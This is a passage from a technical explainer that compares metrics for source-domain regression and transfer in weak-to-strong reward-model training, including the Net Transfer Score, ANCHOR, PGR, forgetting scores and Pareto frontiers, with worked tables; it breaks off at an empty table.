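source gain = student's source accuracy − reference model's source accuracy

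target gain = student's target accuracy − reference model's target accuracy

regression cost = max(0, reference model's source accuracy − student's source accuracy)

NTS = target gain − regression cost

The max function picks the larger of the two values in brackets, so the regression cost is the size of the source loss, or zero if there is none. All four results are in percentage points. In the preprint, the source gain is called Weak-to-Strong Raw Gain (WRG), a name from earlier work, and the target gain is called Absolute OOD Gain (AOG), where OOD stands for out-of-distribution.

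Take the confidence-based Llama student, with HelpSteer3 as the source and Anthropic Helpful as the target. Its source gain is 71.91 − 74.03 = −2.12, so its regression cost is 2.12. Its target gain is 61.02 − 52.96 = 8.06, and its NTS is 8.06 − 2.12 = 5.94. The same steps for all four students give:

| Student | Source gain | Regression cost | Target gain | NTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1.71 | 0 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
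| Confidence-based | −2.12 | 2.12 | 8.06 | 5.94 |
| SEAM | −15.67 | 15.67 | 9.95 | −5.72 |
| ANCHOR | +3.57 | 0 | 8.19 | 8.19 |

SEAM has the largest target gain but the lowest NTS. ANCHOR moves from second on target gain to first on NTS. The confidence-based student's loss on HelpSteer3 lowers its NTS, but it still scores well above the naive student, which lost nothing there.

When a student has a source loss, NTS is twice the change in the plain average of source and target accuracy. This is because subtracting the regression cost is the same as adding the negative source gain, so NTS is the sum of the two gains. For the confidence-based student, the average rises by 2.97 points, half its NTS of 5.94. A large target gain can therefore outweigh a source loss in NTS, just as it can in an average. The two measures differ for students without a source loss, because a source gain raises the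 average but not NTS.

### Results on six datasets

The worked example comes from a larger experiment by Le and colleagues, who used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Each dataset was the source once, with the other two in its category as targets. They ran every combination with both a Llama pair of models and a Qwen pair, which makes 12 source settings and 24 source-target pairs. They averaged accuracies over the three random seeds before calculating the gains and drops.

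The published accuracies give these averages for the four training methods:

| Student | Settings with a source loss | Mean source gain | Mean target gain | Mean regression cost | Mean NTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3 of 12 | +1.20 | 2.43 | 0.33 | 2.10 |
| Confidence-based | 5 of 12 | +0.65 | 2.53 | 0.56 | 1.97 |
| SEAM | 10 of 12 | −6.52 | 0.76 | 7.46 | −6.70 |
| ANCHOR | 0 of 12 | +2.32 | 3.36 | 0 | 3.36 |

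SEAM lost source accuracy on every dataset except PKU-SafeRLHF, not just on HelpSteer3. The worked example is unusually favorable to the confidence-based student, which beats the naive one by about 4.5 points of NTS there but is very slightly behind it on average.

The table also shows why the regression cost needs calculating separately for each source setting. The naive Qwen students lost 3.06 points on HelpSteer3, 0.41 on UltraFeedback and 0.51 on RAIL. But the naive method's mean source gain is +1.20, and putting that average into the formula would give a cost of zero.

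Le and colleagues report that ANCHOR is best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. The 41 are 10 of the 12 source gains, 13 of the 24 target gains and 18 of the 24 Net Transfer Scores.

The count exaggerates the evidence because it includes many results twice. ANCHOR never lost source accuracy, so its NTS equals its target gain on all 24 pairs. The other students' NTS can never exceed their target gain, so whenever ANCHOR has the best target gain on a pair, it also has the best NTS. All 13 of its first places on target gain are therefore counted again among its 18 on NTS, and only the other five depend on the penalty. Without NTS, ANCHOR is best or tied in 23 of 36 comparisons, or 64% instead of 68%.

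Seven of the ANCHOR gains in the main results don't match the accuracies in the appendix, with differences of up to 0.92 points. Recalculating from the appendix lowers the headline count to 36 of 60, which makes ANCHOR's lead slightly less consistent, but ANCHOR still has the best average on every measure. The averages in the table above follow the appendix. The HelpSteer3 results agree in both places, so the worked example isn't affected.

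The preprint is in its third version. Nobody appears to have used NTS in a later paper or published a criticism of it, so for now it can be judged only by its definition and this one set of experiments.

### How ANCHOR works

ANCHOR is the only one of the four methods that never caused a source loss. It is based on the hypothesis that a large pretrained model already has internal features useful for judging many kinds of answers. Training on one dataset with weak labels may replace some of these with features that only help on that dataset, so ANCHOR limits how far the features can move.

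Inside a language model, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. ANCHOR runs each answer through the student and through a frozen copy of the pretrained model, then compares the hidden states in the last layer, just before the student turns them into a score. For an answer of T tokens, with d numbers in each hidden state, the distance is

D = (1 / Td) × the sum of (student's number − frozen copy's number)²,

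where the sum runs over every number in every hidden state of the answer. The prompt's tokens don't count. Dividing by Td makes D an average, so a long answer has no more influence than a short one. If every number moved by 3, D would be 9 for an answer of any length.

Each training comparison contains two answers, a and b. The loss for that comparison is

weak-label loss + λ(D_a + D_b),

where the weak-label loss is the naive student's loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The student can still move its hidden states, but only if this reduces the weak-label loss by more than it adds in penalty. After training, the developer throws the frozen copy away, so the finished reward model runs at its usual speed. In a timing test on UltraFeedback, ANCHOR took 14% longer to train than the naive method and needed no extra memory.

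A light penalty worked best. The Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 had these gains:

| λ | Source gain | Target gain, Anthropic Helpful | Target gain, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.58 | 5.25 | 6.33 |
| 0.001 | 2.69 | 7.10 | 6.69 |
| 0.0001 | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |
| 0 (naive student) | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |

All three gains rise as the penalty gets lighter, then drop when it is removed. Le and colleagues tested no penalty strengths between 0.0001 and zero, so the best strength could well be lower than the one they used.

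They also looked at the hidden states directly and found that ANCHOR generally kept them closer to the pretrained model's than naive or confidence-based training did, as intended. But the strongest penalty kept them closest of all and gave the worst accuracy of the three strengths, so staying close helps only up to a point.

A second test measured how much information about preferences the hidden states still contained. Le and colleagues froze three students trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a simple linear classifier to each one's hidden states, using the original human labels. The classifier for ANCHOR was more accurate than the one for the naive student by 4.12 points on HelpSteer3, 4.89 on Anthropic Helpful, and only 0.92 on UltraFeedback. These results fit the hypothesis about lost features, but they don't establish that keeping those features improved the reward model.

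### Simpler alternatives to ANCHOR

ANCHOR may help only because it makes the student change less during training. Le and colleagues tried several easier ways to do that.

All their models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The rank determines how many weights are added. One alternative was to lower the rank from 16 to 8. Another was early stopping, which uses accuracy on source validation data to decide when to end training. A third was weight interpolation, which keeps only a fraction of the change that training made to the naive student's weights.

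These are the results for the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3:

| Method | Source gain | Target gain, Anthropic Helpful | Target gain, UltraFeedback | NTS, Anthropic Helpful | NTS, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 | 8.19 | 7.93 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
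| Interpolation, 75% of the change | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Interpolation, 50% | −17.20 | 3.73 | −10.01 | −13.47 | −27.21 |
| Interpolation, 25% | −22.01 | −0.30 | −15.39 | −22.31 | −37.40 |

Changing the model less seems to help somewhat. Early stopping, the lower rank and the mildest interpolation all transferred better than the naive student, but none came close to ANCHOR on Anthropic Helpful. Interpolating further, to 25% of the change, reduced the reward model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 to about 52%, barely better than guessing.

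The 50% row shows why NTS is useful. On Anthropic Helpful, that model gained more than twice as much as the naive student, so a developer who looked only at this target would prefer it. Its NTS is −13.47 because its performance collapsed on HelpSteer3.

L2-SP, which penalizes changes to the weights themselves, was more competitive. One of its three settings beat ANCHOR by 1.10 points on UltraFeedback but gained about half as much as ANCHOR on Anthropic Helpful. No L2-SP setting beat ANCHOR on average over the two targets.

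The alternatives did worse with Qwen. The naive Qwen student lost 3.06 points on HelpSteer3, and early stopping, the lower rank and all three interpolations lost even more, while ANCHOR gained 0.33. Le and colleagues conclude that smaller updates, shorter training or reduced capacity can't by themselves explain ANCHOR's results. That seems right for HelpSteer3, but the only alternative they tried on other data was interpolation, with one model family and one dataset (RAIL).

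ANCHOR's clearest failure was the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3, which lost accuracy on Anthropic Helpful. All four Qwen students have a negative NTS on this pair:

| Qwen student | Source gain | Target gain | NTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −3.06 | −0.04 | −3.10 |
| Confidence-based | −2.30 | −1.58 | −3.88 |
| SEAM | −11.59 | 8.20 | −3.39 |
| ANCHOR | +0.33 | −2.61 | −2.61 |

ANCHOR has the worst target gain of the four but the best NTS, so this failure counts as one of its 41 first places. A developer can't tell from an NTS ranking whether even the best model is any good. The scores themselves are more informative, since a negative score means the student did worse than its supervisor on at least one of the two domains.

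ANCHOR changes how the student learns from weak labels. Jeon and colleagues, whose image classifiers often performed worse than their supervisors, also changed the supervision. Their method, RAVEN, uses several weak models and learns how best to combine them while training the student.

### Source gains don't count

If two students have equal target gains, one that gains 5 points on the source domain gets the same NTS as one that gains nothing there. This is because the score is meant to measure transfer and correct it for damage. NTS is therefore a poor measure of which student is better overall.

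One case is a variant of ANCHOR that applies the penalty to middle layers instead of the last one. With Llama and HelpSteer3, the variant's NTS on UltraFeedback was 8.22, against 7.93 for the standard version, but its source gain was only 2.14, against 3.57. The variant ranks first on NTS, even though the standard version's combined gain is more than a point higher.

Because the NTS ignores source gains, the choice of reference model can also change the order of the students. On UltraFeedback, with the weak supervisor as the reference, the confidence-based Llama student has an NTS of 5.52 and the naive student has 4.80. If the naive student is the model in use and so becomes the reference, its own NTS is zero. The confidence-based student then has a target gain of 2.84 and a source loss of 3.83, so its NTS is −0.99.

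Both calculations use the same accuracies, but a developer would choose the confidence-based student after the first and the naive one after the second. The students differ by 3.83 points on HelpSteer3, but only 2.12 of those points count when the reference is the weak supervisor, because the other 1.71 are the naive student's source gain. Changing the reference doesn't change how students rank on source gain or target gain alone, because it moves every student by the same amount.

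Because of the cut-off at zero, chance losses add to the regression cost but chance gains don't reduce it, so even a student exactly as good as its reference will have a small regression cost on average.

### More than one target

Each NTS covers one target, but all of them subtract the same regression. SEAM's loss of 15.67 points on HelpSteer3 lowers its score on Anthropic Helpful from 9.95 to −5.72 and its score on UltraFeedback from 6.25 to −9.42.

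Averaging these scores is fine. The mean of −5.72 and −9.42 is −7.57, which equals the mean target gain of 8.10 minus the source loss of 15.67. Adding them is a mistake, because the total includes the same source loss once for each target. Here it is subtracted twice, giving −15.14. SEAM's two target gains add up to 16.20, and subtracting the source loss once leaves +0.53.

The mean NTS counts the source loss at full weight however many targets there are, whereas in a plain average over all domains the source matters less with each target added. This is useful to anyone worried about source losses. But like the target mean, the mean NTS can hide a loss on one of the targets, as it does for ANCHOR's Qwen student.

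### What a source point should cost

In NTS, a one-point gain in target accuracy offsets a one-point loss in source accuracy. A source loss lowers the score but doesn't disqualify the student. The confidence-based student's advantage over the naive one in the worked example depends on this rule, which can also put a student with a source loss in first place. When Le and colleagues trained Qwen students on UltraFeedback and tested them on Anthropic Helpful, SEAM had the highest NTS, 3.50, despite losing 2.38 points on UltraFeedback. ANCHOR lost nothing on UltraFeedback and came second with 3.13.

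A different rate is easy to build in. With a cost weight w, the score becomes

weighted NTS = target gain − w × regression cost.

The ordinary NTS has w = 1. For the Llama students on Anthropic Helpful, other weights give these scores:

| Student | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Confidence-based | 8.06 | 7.53 | 5.94 | 3.82 | −0.42 |
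| SEAM | 9.95 | 6.03 | −5.72 | −21.39 | −52.73 |
| ANCHOR | 8.19 | 8.19 | 8.19 | 8.19 | 8.19 |

The confidence-based student's score, 8.06 − 2.12w, equals the naive student's score of 1.46 at w = 6.60 / 2.12 = 3.11. A developer would have to weight a source point more than three times as heavily as a target point before preferring the naive student. SEAM falls behind the naive student at a much lower weight, w = 8.49 / 15.67 = 0.54, and behind ANCHOR at w = 0.11.

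The four students therefore rank in the same order for any weight between 0.54 and 3.11, so moderate changes from a weight of one don't affect the ranking here. The ranking is more sensitive to the weight on UltraFeedback, where the confidence-based student falls behind the naive one at a weight of 1.34.

One way to choose w is to estimate how the reward model will be used. Suppose a share s of the comparisons it has to judge will come from the source domain and the rest from the target. If a student has a source loss, its overall accuracy changes by

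(1 − s) × target gain − s × regression cost.

Dividing by 1 − s turns this into the weighted NTS, with w = s / (1 − s). The weight w should be 1 if the comparisons are split evenly between source and target, 3 if three-quarters come from the source, and 0.25 if a fifth do.

By this calculation, the weight of 3.11 corresponds to a source share of 76%. But weighted NTS leaves out the naive student's gain of 1.71 points on HelpSteer3, which would matter to a developer who uses the model mostly on source data. With that gain included, the naive student is more accurate overall when the source share exceeds 63%. Between 63% and 76%, weighted NTS would lead the developer to choose the less accurate student.

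The best argument for fixing the weight w at one is that it stops researchers from choosing a value after seeing their results. If they could choose, they could often find a value that favoured their own method. A fixed weight also makes scores from different papers easier to compare. With a weight of one, a positive score means that the student gained more points on the target than it lost on the source.

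However, a percentage point doesn't matter equally on every dataset. In the worked example, replacing the weak supervisor with the strong ceiling would raise accuracy by 5.31 points on HelpSteer3 and by 8.02 on Anthropic Helpful, so a point on HelpSteer3 is a larger share of the improvement possible from better training. Errors also differ in their consequences. If a reward model learns one user's tastes but gets worse at judging safety, as happened in Dong and colleagues' experiments, the trade is probably bad even if the gain and loss in points are equal.

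On balance, a weight of one is a sensible default for a published comparison, where nobody knows how readers will use the model. A developer who knows how the model will be used should choose a weight before testing and report the ordinary NTS next to the weighted one. Even a high weight doesn't rule out a source loss. At w = 4, a target gain of more than 8.48 points would still outweigh the confidence-based student's loss of 2.12 points, so a developer who can't accept a loss of that size needs a separate limit on it.

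## Other scores and rules compared on the same models

Continual learning is the study of models that learn one task after another, and researchers there were measuring lost abilities long before NTS. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed their measures, most work in the field reported only the average accuracy over all tasks. They tested the model on every task after each stage of training. Write R(i, j) for the accuracy on task j once the model has finished training on task i. With T tasks in all,

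backward transfer = the sum of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over the old tasks i = 1 to T − 1, divided by T − 1.

Each term compares the final accuracy on an old task with the accuracy just after the model learned it. A positive result means later training improved accuracy on old tasks on average, and a large negative result indicates catastrophic forgetting.

Backward transfer can fall while average accuracy rises. In one experiment, models learned 20 tasks, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The average accuracy of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own method, GEM, rose from 86% after one pass through each task's data to 89% after five, while its backward transfer fell from +5 points to −2.

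A model with good backward transfer can still have low accuracy. In the same experiment, a separate small network for each task had a backward transfer of zero, because training on later tasks never changed the earlier networks. Their average accuracy after one pass was only 56%.

### Gains that cancel losses

The main weakness of backward transfer is that it is an average. If a reward model's accuracy changes by +4, +2 and −6 points on three old domains, its backward transfer is 0, the same as if nothing had changed.

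Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, a study of how to fine-tune language models with less forgetting, count only the losses:

forgetting score = the average of min(change, 0) over the old benchmarks.

The min function picks the smaller of its two values, so every gain becomes zero. The same three changes now give (0 + 0 − 6) / 3 = −2. Each change is measured against the model before fine-tuning. In one reported run, a small Qwen model improved from 48.1% to 62.4% on a maths benchmark, while its accuracy on school science questions dropped from 66.9% to 45.2%. If the science questions were the only old benchmark, its forgetting score would be −21.7.

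This score still divides by the number of benchmarks. If the 6-point loss were the only loss among 12 benchmarks, the score would be −0.5, which looks harmless. An evaluator with many old domains should therefore also report the largest single loss.

It also matters when the gains are removed. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FreeMOCA*, who train classifiers to recognise malicious software, take the average first:

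forgetting = −min(backward transfer, 0).

Changes of +4, +2 and −6 then give a forgetting of zero, so this version has the same weakness as backward transfer. On a dataset of Android malware, their method had a backward transfer of +14.8 points. Its forgetting was therefore 0, and its "remembering" score (1 minus forgetting) was a perfect 1. Both figures would be the same even if some old tasks had got much worse.

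Some of their published forgetting figures for competing methods don't follow this formula either. EWC, an older method, had a backward transfer of −0.4059 on Windows malware, which should give a forgetting of 0.4059, but the table lists 0.4482. Forgetting scores from different papers are hard to compare without checking how each team calculated them.

Backward transfer doesn't quite fit the HelpSteer3 example, because the students have no earlier version that had just learned the source domain. The nearest equivalent is the source gain, with the weak supervisor as the reference. With only one source domain, gains on one source domain can't offset losses on another, and the loss-only score is the regression cost with a minus sign. This score leaves out the target domain, so a student that only matched its supervisor on both domains would tie for first place.

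### Harmonic mean and worst-domain accuracy

Some scores combine the two accuracies in a way that is meant to stop a strong domain from making up for a weak one. The harmonic mean of source accuracy a and target accuracy b is

2ab / (a + b).

It equals the plain mean when a and b are the same and falls below it as they move apart. Worst-domain accuracy goes further and keeps only the lower of the two. For HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, the results are:

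| Model | Plain mean | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean of points above 50 | Worst-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 63.50 | 61.75 | 5.27 | 52.96 |
| Naive student | 65.08 | 63.33 | 7.54 | 54.42 |
| Confidence-based student | 66.47 | 66.02 | 14.66 | 61.02 |
| SEAM student | 60.64 | 60.55 | 10.15 | 58.36 |
| ANCHOR student | 69.38 | 68.40 | 15.88 | 61.15 |

The harmonic mean puts SEAM 1.20 points below its supervisor, so it seems to have caught the loss on HelpSteer3. But the plain mean puts SEAM 2.86 points below, which means that the harmonic mean was the more lenient of the two. The reason is clearer when the formula is written another way:

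harmonic mean = plain mean − (a − b)² / (4 × plain mean).

The supervisor's two accuracies are 21 points apart, which takes 1.75 points off its mean. SEAM's are less than 5 points apart, which takes off only 0.09. SEAM is rewarded for balance that comes largely from the collapse of its source accuracy. The gap between source and target accuracy has the same flaw.

A student with SEAM's target accuracy could lose 13.4 points on HelpSteer3 before its harmonic mean fell below the supervisor's. It could lose 9.95 points, the size of the target gain, before its plain mean did.

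The harmonic mean also depends on where the scale starts. Random guessing gives 50% in a pairwise test, so one could reasonably subtract 50 points from each accuracy first. SEAM then scores 10.15 and its supervisor 5.27, which reverses their ranking. The supervisor scores so low because it is only 2.96 points better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful, and a harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller number. The two versions disagree and neither is obviously wrong, which is a good reason not to rely on either to detect a source-domain regression.

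Worst-domain accuracy helps find models that are nearly useless on some domain, but it measures regression poorly in this example because Anthropic Helpful was the supervisor's weaker domain. SEAM scores 58.36 and the naive student 54.42, even though the naive student improved on both datasets. A student that did well on the target could lose 21 points on HelpSteer3 before its worst-domain accuracy fell below the supervisor's.

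Taking the lower of the two gains instead of the lower of the two accuracies fixes this. ANCHOR then scores 3.57, the naive student 1.46, the confidence-based student −2.12 and SEAM −15.67. The rule is strict, because the confidence-based student's gain of 8.06 points on Anthropic Helpful adds nothing to its score.

### Performance gap recovered

A gain of 2 points means more when only 3 were available than when 20 were. Burns and colleagues allowed for this in their weak-to-strong experiments by reporting the performance gap recovered (PGR):

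PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

All three accuracies come from the same test set. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the strong ceiling has a PGR of 1, or 100%.

On HelpSteer3, the supervisor and the ceiling are 5.31 points apart. Dividing each source gain by this gap gives a PGR of 67.2% for ANCHOR, 32.2% for the naive student, −39.9% for the confidence-based student and −295.1% for SEAM. The divisor is the same for all four, so the ranking doesn't change. These values don't measure performance on the target domain.

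PGR causes problems when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper on weak-to-strong training, notes that PGR usually lies between 0 and 1, but about three-quarters of the 48 source-domain values in Le and colleagues' experiments lie outside that range. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen supervisor and the strong ceiling differ by only 0.08 points, which is about one of the 1,222 test comparisons. The confidence-based student gained 1.23 points, so its PGR is 1,537.5%.

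That number is almost entirely due to chance variation in the denominator, which is the ceiling's accuracy minus the supervisor's. Both accuracies had standard deviations of more than 0.4 points across training runs, at least five times the gap between them. If the ceiling had scored 0.16 points lower, the same student would have had a PGR of −1,537.5%. Le and colleagues warn readers about such extreme values and include PGR only for comparison with earlier work.

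Mean PGR is even less reliable. Over Le and colleagues' 12 source settings, it is 196% for the confidence-based method and 141% for the naive one, although the naive method has the larger mean source gain (1.20 points against 0.65). Without the two settings with the smallest distances, the order reverses and the means are 15% and 49%. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues used the median, which is much less sensitive to a few huge ratios. The medians over all 12 of Le and colleagues' settings are 24% for the confidence-based method and 86% for the naive one.

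PGR can also turn a loss into an apparent success. Le and colleagues report it only for the source domain, but a developer could also calculate it for a target domain. For the Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, the denominator on Anthropic Helpful is negative because the strong ceiling was 1.03 points below the weak supervisor. ANCHOR's loss of 2.61 points therefore becomes a PGR of +253%, and SEAM's gain of 8.20 points becomes −796%. Anyone who reports PGR should give the three accuracies with it and leave the ratio out when the ceiling isn't clearly above the supervisor.

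*Discrepancies are Virtue* adds an "outperforming ratio", which compares the student with the same large model trained only on the available true labels. A ratio below 1 means that those few labels produce a better model than the weak supervisor's labels do. This is worth checking before using weak supervision, but the ratio doesn't separate source-domain from target-domain performance either.

### Scaling by headroom

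An evaluator can avoid tiny denominators by measuring the room for improvement from random guessing instead of from the weak supervisor. This headroom is a ceiling accuracy minus 50. Dividing both parts of NTS by it gives

scaled score = target gain / (target ceiling − 50) − regression cost / (source ceiling − 50).

A point on a hard dataset is meant to count for more than a point on an easy one. The source ceiling is 79.34%, the strong ceiling's score on HelpSteer3. The target ceiling could be either 72.64%, the target-trained model's score on Anthropic Helpful, or 60.98%, the strong ceiling's score on the same dataset.

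| Student | Scaled score, target ceiling 72.64 | Scaled score, target ceiling 60.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Confidence-based | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| SEAM | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| ANCHOR | 0.36 | 0.75 |

SEAM has a negative score and ranks last with the first ceiling. With the second, its score is well above zero and higher than the naive student's.

The choice of ceiling determines how much weight a source point gets. Multiplying the scaled score by the target headroom turns it into weighted NTS, with a weight equal to the target headroom divided by the source headroom. The weight is 22.64 / 29.34 = 0.77 with the first ceiling and 10.98 / 29.34 = 0.37 with the second. SEAM breaks even at a weight of 0.63, which lies between them.

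The first ceiling is easier to defend because it is set the same way in both domains, by a model trained on the domain's own labels. The second is low enough that SEAM and two other students scored above it. Still, a developer who wants a weight other than 1 would do better to choose it openly than to let the choice of ceiling determine it.

### Differential elicitation

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, wanted to know how much of what a pretrained model can already do on a target domain comes out after training on a different one. They built a benchmark of 15 difficult changes of domain, such as from easy instructions to hard ones, and used two measures:

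elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

S is the target accuracy of the model trained on source data. T is roughly the accuracy of the same pretrained model after training on target data. Z is the pretrained model's accuracy before any further training, when it picks the answer it predicts as more likely text.

Subtracting Z avoids crediting a training method with what the pretrained model could already do. This mattered in Clymer and colleagues' experiments. On average over the 69 changes of domain they tried, a reward model made from LLaMA-30B was right on 66% of target examples but agreed with the untrained rule on 70%.

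Le and colleagues don't report Z, so differential elicitation can't be calculated for the HelpSteer3 example. Elicitation, with 72.64 as T, is 86.6% for SEAM, 84.2% for ANCHOR, 84.0% for the confidence-based student and 74.9% for the naive student. Random guessing would score 68.8%, so these figures are less impressive than they look. All four students started from the same pretrained model and would share the same Z, so differential elicitation would rank them in the same order as elicitation does.

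SEAM comes first because both measures use only results on the target. They suit Clymer and colleagues' question about transfer, but a source-domain regression of any size would leave them unchanged. The GENIES results show how much a second figure can add. LoRA and CCS both had an average differential elicitation of 4%. (CCS searches a model's hidden states for a direction corresponding to truth.) But when Clymer and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of data, LoRA's accuracy was 94% and CCS's was 53%. A developer who uses either measure to choose a reward model also needs the source gain.

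### Setting a limit on the loss

A constraint treats the two domains differently. It rejects every student whose source loss is larger than the tolerated loss and ranks the rest by target gain. No target gain, however large, can rescue a rejected student. For HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, the outcome depends on the limit as follows:

| Tolerated loss, points | Accepted students, largest target gain first |
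|---|---|
| Below 2.12 | ANCHOR, naive |
| 2.12 to below 15.67 | ANCHOR, confidence-based, naive |
| 15.67 or more | SEAM, ANCHOR, confidence-based, naive |

ANCHOR is the best choice for any limit a developer would seriously consider. The rule's weakness is that a tiny change in the limit can change the ranking. It excludes the confidence-based student at a tolerated loss of 2.11 points but ranks it second at 2.12, although a single test comparison changes the HelpSteer3 score by far more than 0.01 points. The limit therefore needs to be fixed in advance, and the test has to allow for chance.

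If a rule only limits the loss on the source domain, source scores don't affect the ranking of students within that limit. With a limit of 3 points, a student that lost 2.9 points on the source domain would rank above one that gained 5 there, provided the first student's gain on the target domain was 0.01 points larger.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's training method, GEM, stores some examples from each old task. Before each training step, it checks whether the step would increase the loss on any of these stored sets, and if so, it replaces the step with the closest one that wouldn't. Each old task has a separate constraint, so an improvement on one can't offset a decline on another, as it can in backward transfer.

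GEM constrains the loss on a small set of stored training examples, but developers need accuracy on new ones. Backward transfer was −2 points after five passes through the rotated digits, so accuracy on new examples can fall despite the constraint. A developer who trains with such a constraint still has to test for a source-domain regression afterwards.

### Pareto plots

A Pareto plot compares models without weighting source accuracy against target accuracy or setting a limit on either. Each model is a point, with source accuracy on one axis and target accuracy on the other. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier, and a developer who considers only these two measures has no reason to choose a model outside it.

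Of the four students, only ANCHOR and SEAM remain on the frontier. ANCHOR has the highest accuracy on HelpSteer3 and SEAM the highest on Anthropic Helpful. ANCHOR dominates the other two students. On Anthropic Helpful, it leads the naive student by a wide margin but the confidence-based student by only 0.13 points, or about three of 2,332 comparisons. If those three had gone the other way, the confidence-based student would have stayed on the frontier despite being 5.69 points less accurate than ANCHOR on HelpSteer3.

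ANCHOR dominates early stopping, L2-SP and the other simpler alternatives, so including them doesn't change this frontier. With UltraFeedback as the target instead, ANCHOR beats the other three students on both axes, so it is the only one on the frontier.

Being on the Pareto frontier doesn't show that a student has kept its source-domain accuracy. SEAM would be on the frontier even if its accuracy on HelpSteer3 had fallen to 50%, because no other student matches it on Anthropic Helpful. The plot also has no reference model, so to see a source-domain regression, an evaluator has to add the weak supervisor as a point and draw a line at the supervisor's source accuracy.

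Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used Pareto frontiers to compare training methods for policies. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a new skill (maths, science questions or using software tools), either by supervised fine-tuning on example answers or by reinforcement learning with GRPO. Training harder usually makes a model both learn more and forget more, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and drew a frontier for each method, rather than comparing a single model from each.

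The models trained with reinforcement learning improved on the new skill with almost no decline on older benchmarks. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar levels on the new skill only by losing older abilities, most sharply in maths. This is stronger evidence about the two methods than any pair of scores would be, although a method is more likely to produce a lucky point on the frontier when researchers train more models with it.

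The HelpSteer3 comparison is incomplete because Le and colleagues report three strengths of ANCHOR's penalty but only one version of SEAM. A shorter or gentler version of SEAM might have kept more source accuracy while still doing well on Anthropic Helpful, so the plot is stronger evidence about this SEAM student than about SEAM as a method.

### The rankings side by side

The table below ranks the four Llama students by each score or rule, with HelpSteer3 as the source and Anthropic Helpful as the target. The constraint's tolerated loss of 1 point is illustrative.

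ANCHOR is first, or tied for first, on every score except elicitation, so someone choosing one of these four students would rarely choose badly, whichever score they used. The other students' ranks vary much more between scores. SEAM ranges from first to last, and the naive student, which improved on both datasets, comes last on four of the scores. Those four either leave out the source domain or give a lot of weight to the naive student's low accuracy on Anthropic Helpful.

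| Score or rule | Naive | Confidence-based | SEAM | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net Transfer Score | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Source gain, or PGR on the source | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Loss-only forgetting score | 1 (tied) | 3 | 4 | 1 (tied) |
| Harmonic mean | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean of points above 50 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Worst-domain accuracy | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Lower of the two gains | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
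| Headroom scaling, target ceiling 72.64 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Headroom scaling, target ceiling 60.98 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Elicitation | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Constraint, tolerated loss of 1 point | 2 | rejected | rejected | 1 |
| Pareto frontier | dropped | dropped | kept | kept |

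## Counting the comparisons a model newly gets wrong

The naive student scored 75.74% on HelpSteer3, 1.71 points above its weak supervisor, so it has no source-domain regression. It may still have got many comparisons wrong that the supervisor got right, as long as it corrected slightly more of the supervisor's errors. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, so an evaluator has to check both models' answers on each comparison.

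### The before-and-after table

Each model is either right or wrong on a comparison, so there are four possible outcomes. The totals in the table below follow from the published HelpSteer3 accuracies. Le and colleagues don't report the count for each outcome, so those four counts are made up for illustration.

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 617 | 60 | 677 |
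| Supervisor wrong | 76 | 162 | 238 |
| Total | 693 | 222 | 915 |

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of updates to image classifiers, call the 60 comparisons that only the older model got right negative flips. The 76 that only the newer model got right are positive flips. The other 779 comparisons don't affect the difference in accuracy, so

change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / number of comparisons.

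Here that is 16 / 915, or 1.7 points. With 160 negative and 176 positive flips, the change would be exactly the same.

Researchers divide the number of negative flips by different totals, sometimes under the same name. Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as a share of all test items. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of items the old model got right. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, also calculate the negative flip impact, which is the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make.

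Yan and colleagues add a relative rate, which divides the number of negative flips by the number expected if the two models' errors were independent. For the naive student, the expected number is 74.03% × 24.26% of 915, or about 164.

| Measure | Divisor | Result for 60 negative flips |
|---|---|---|
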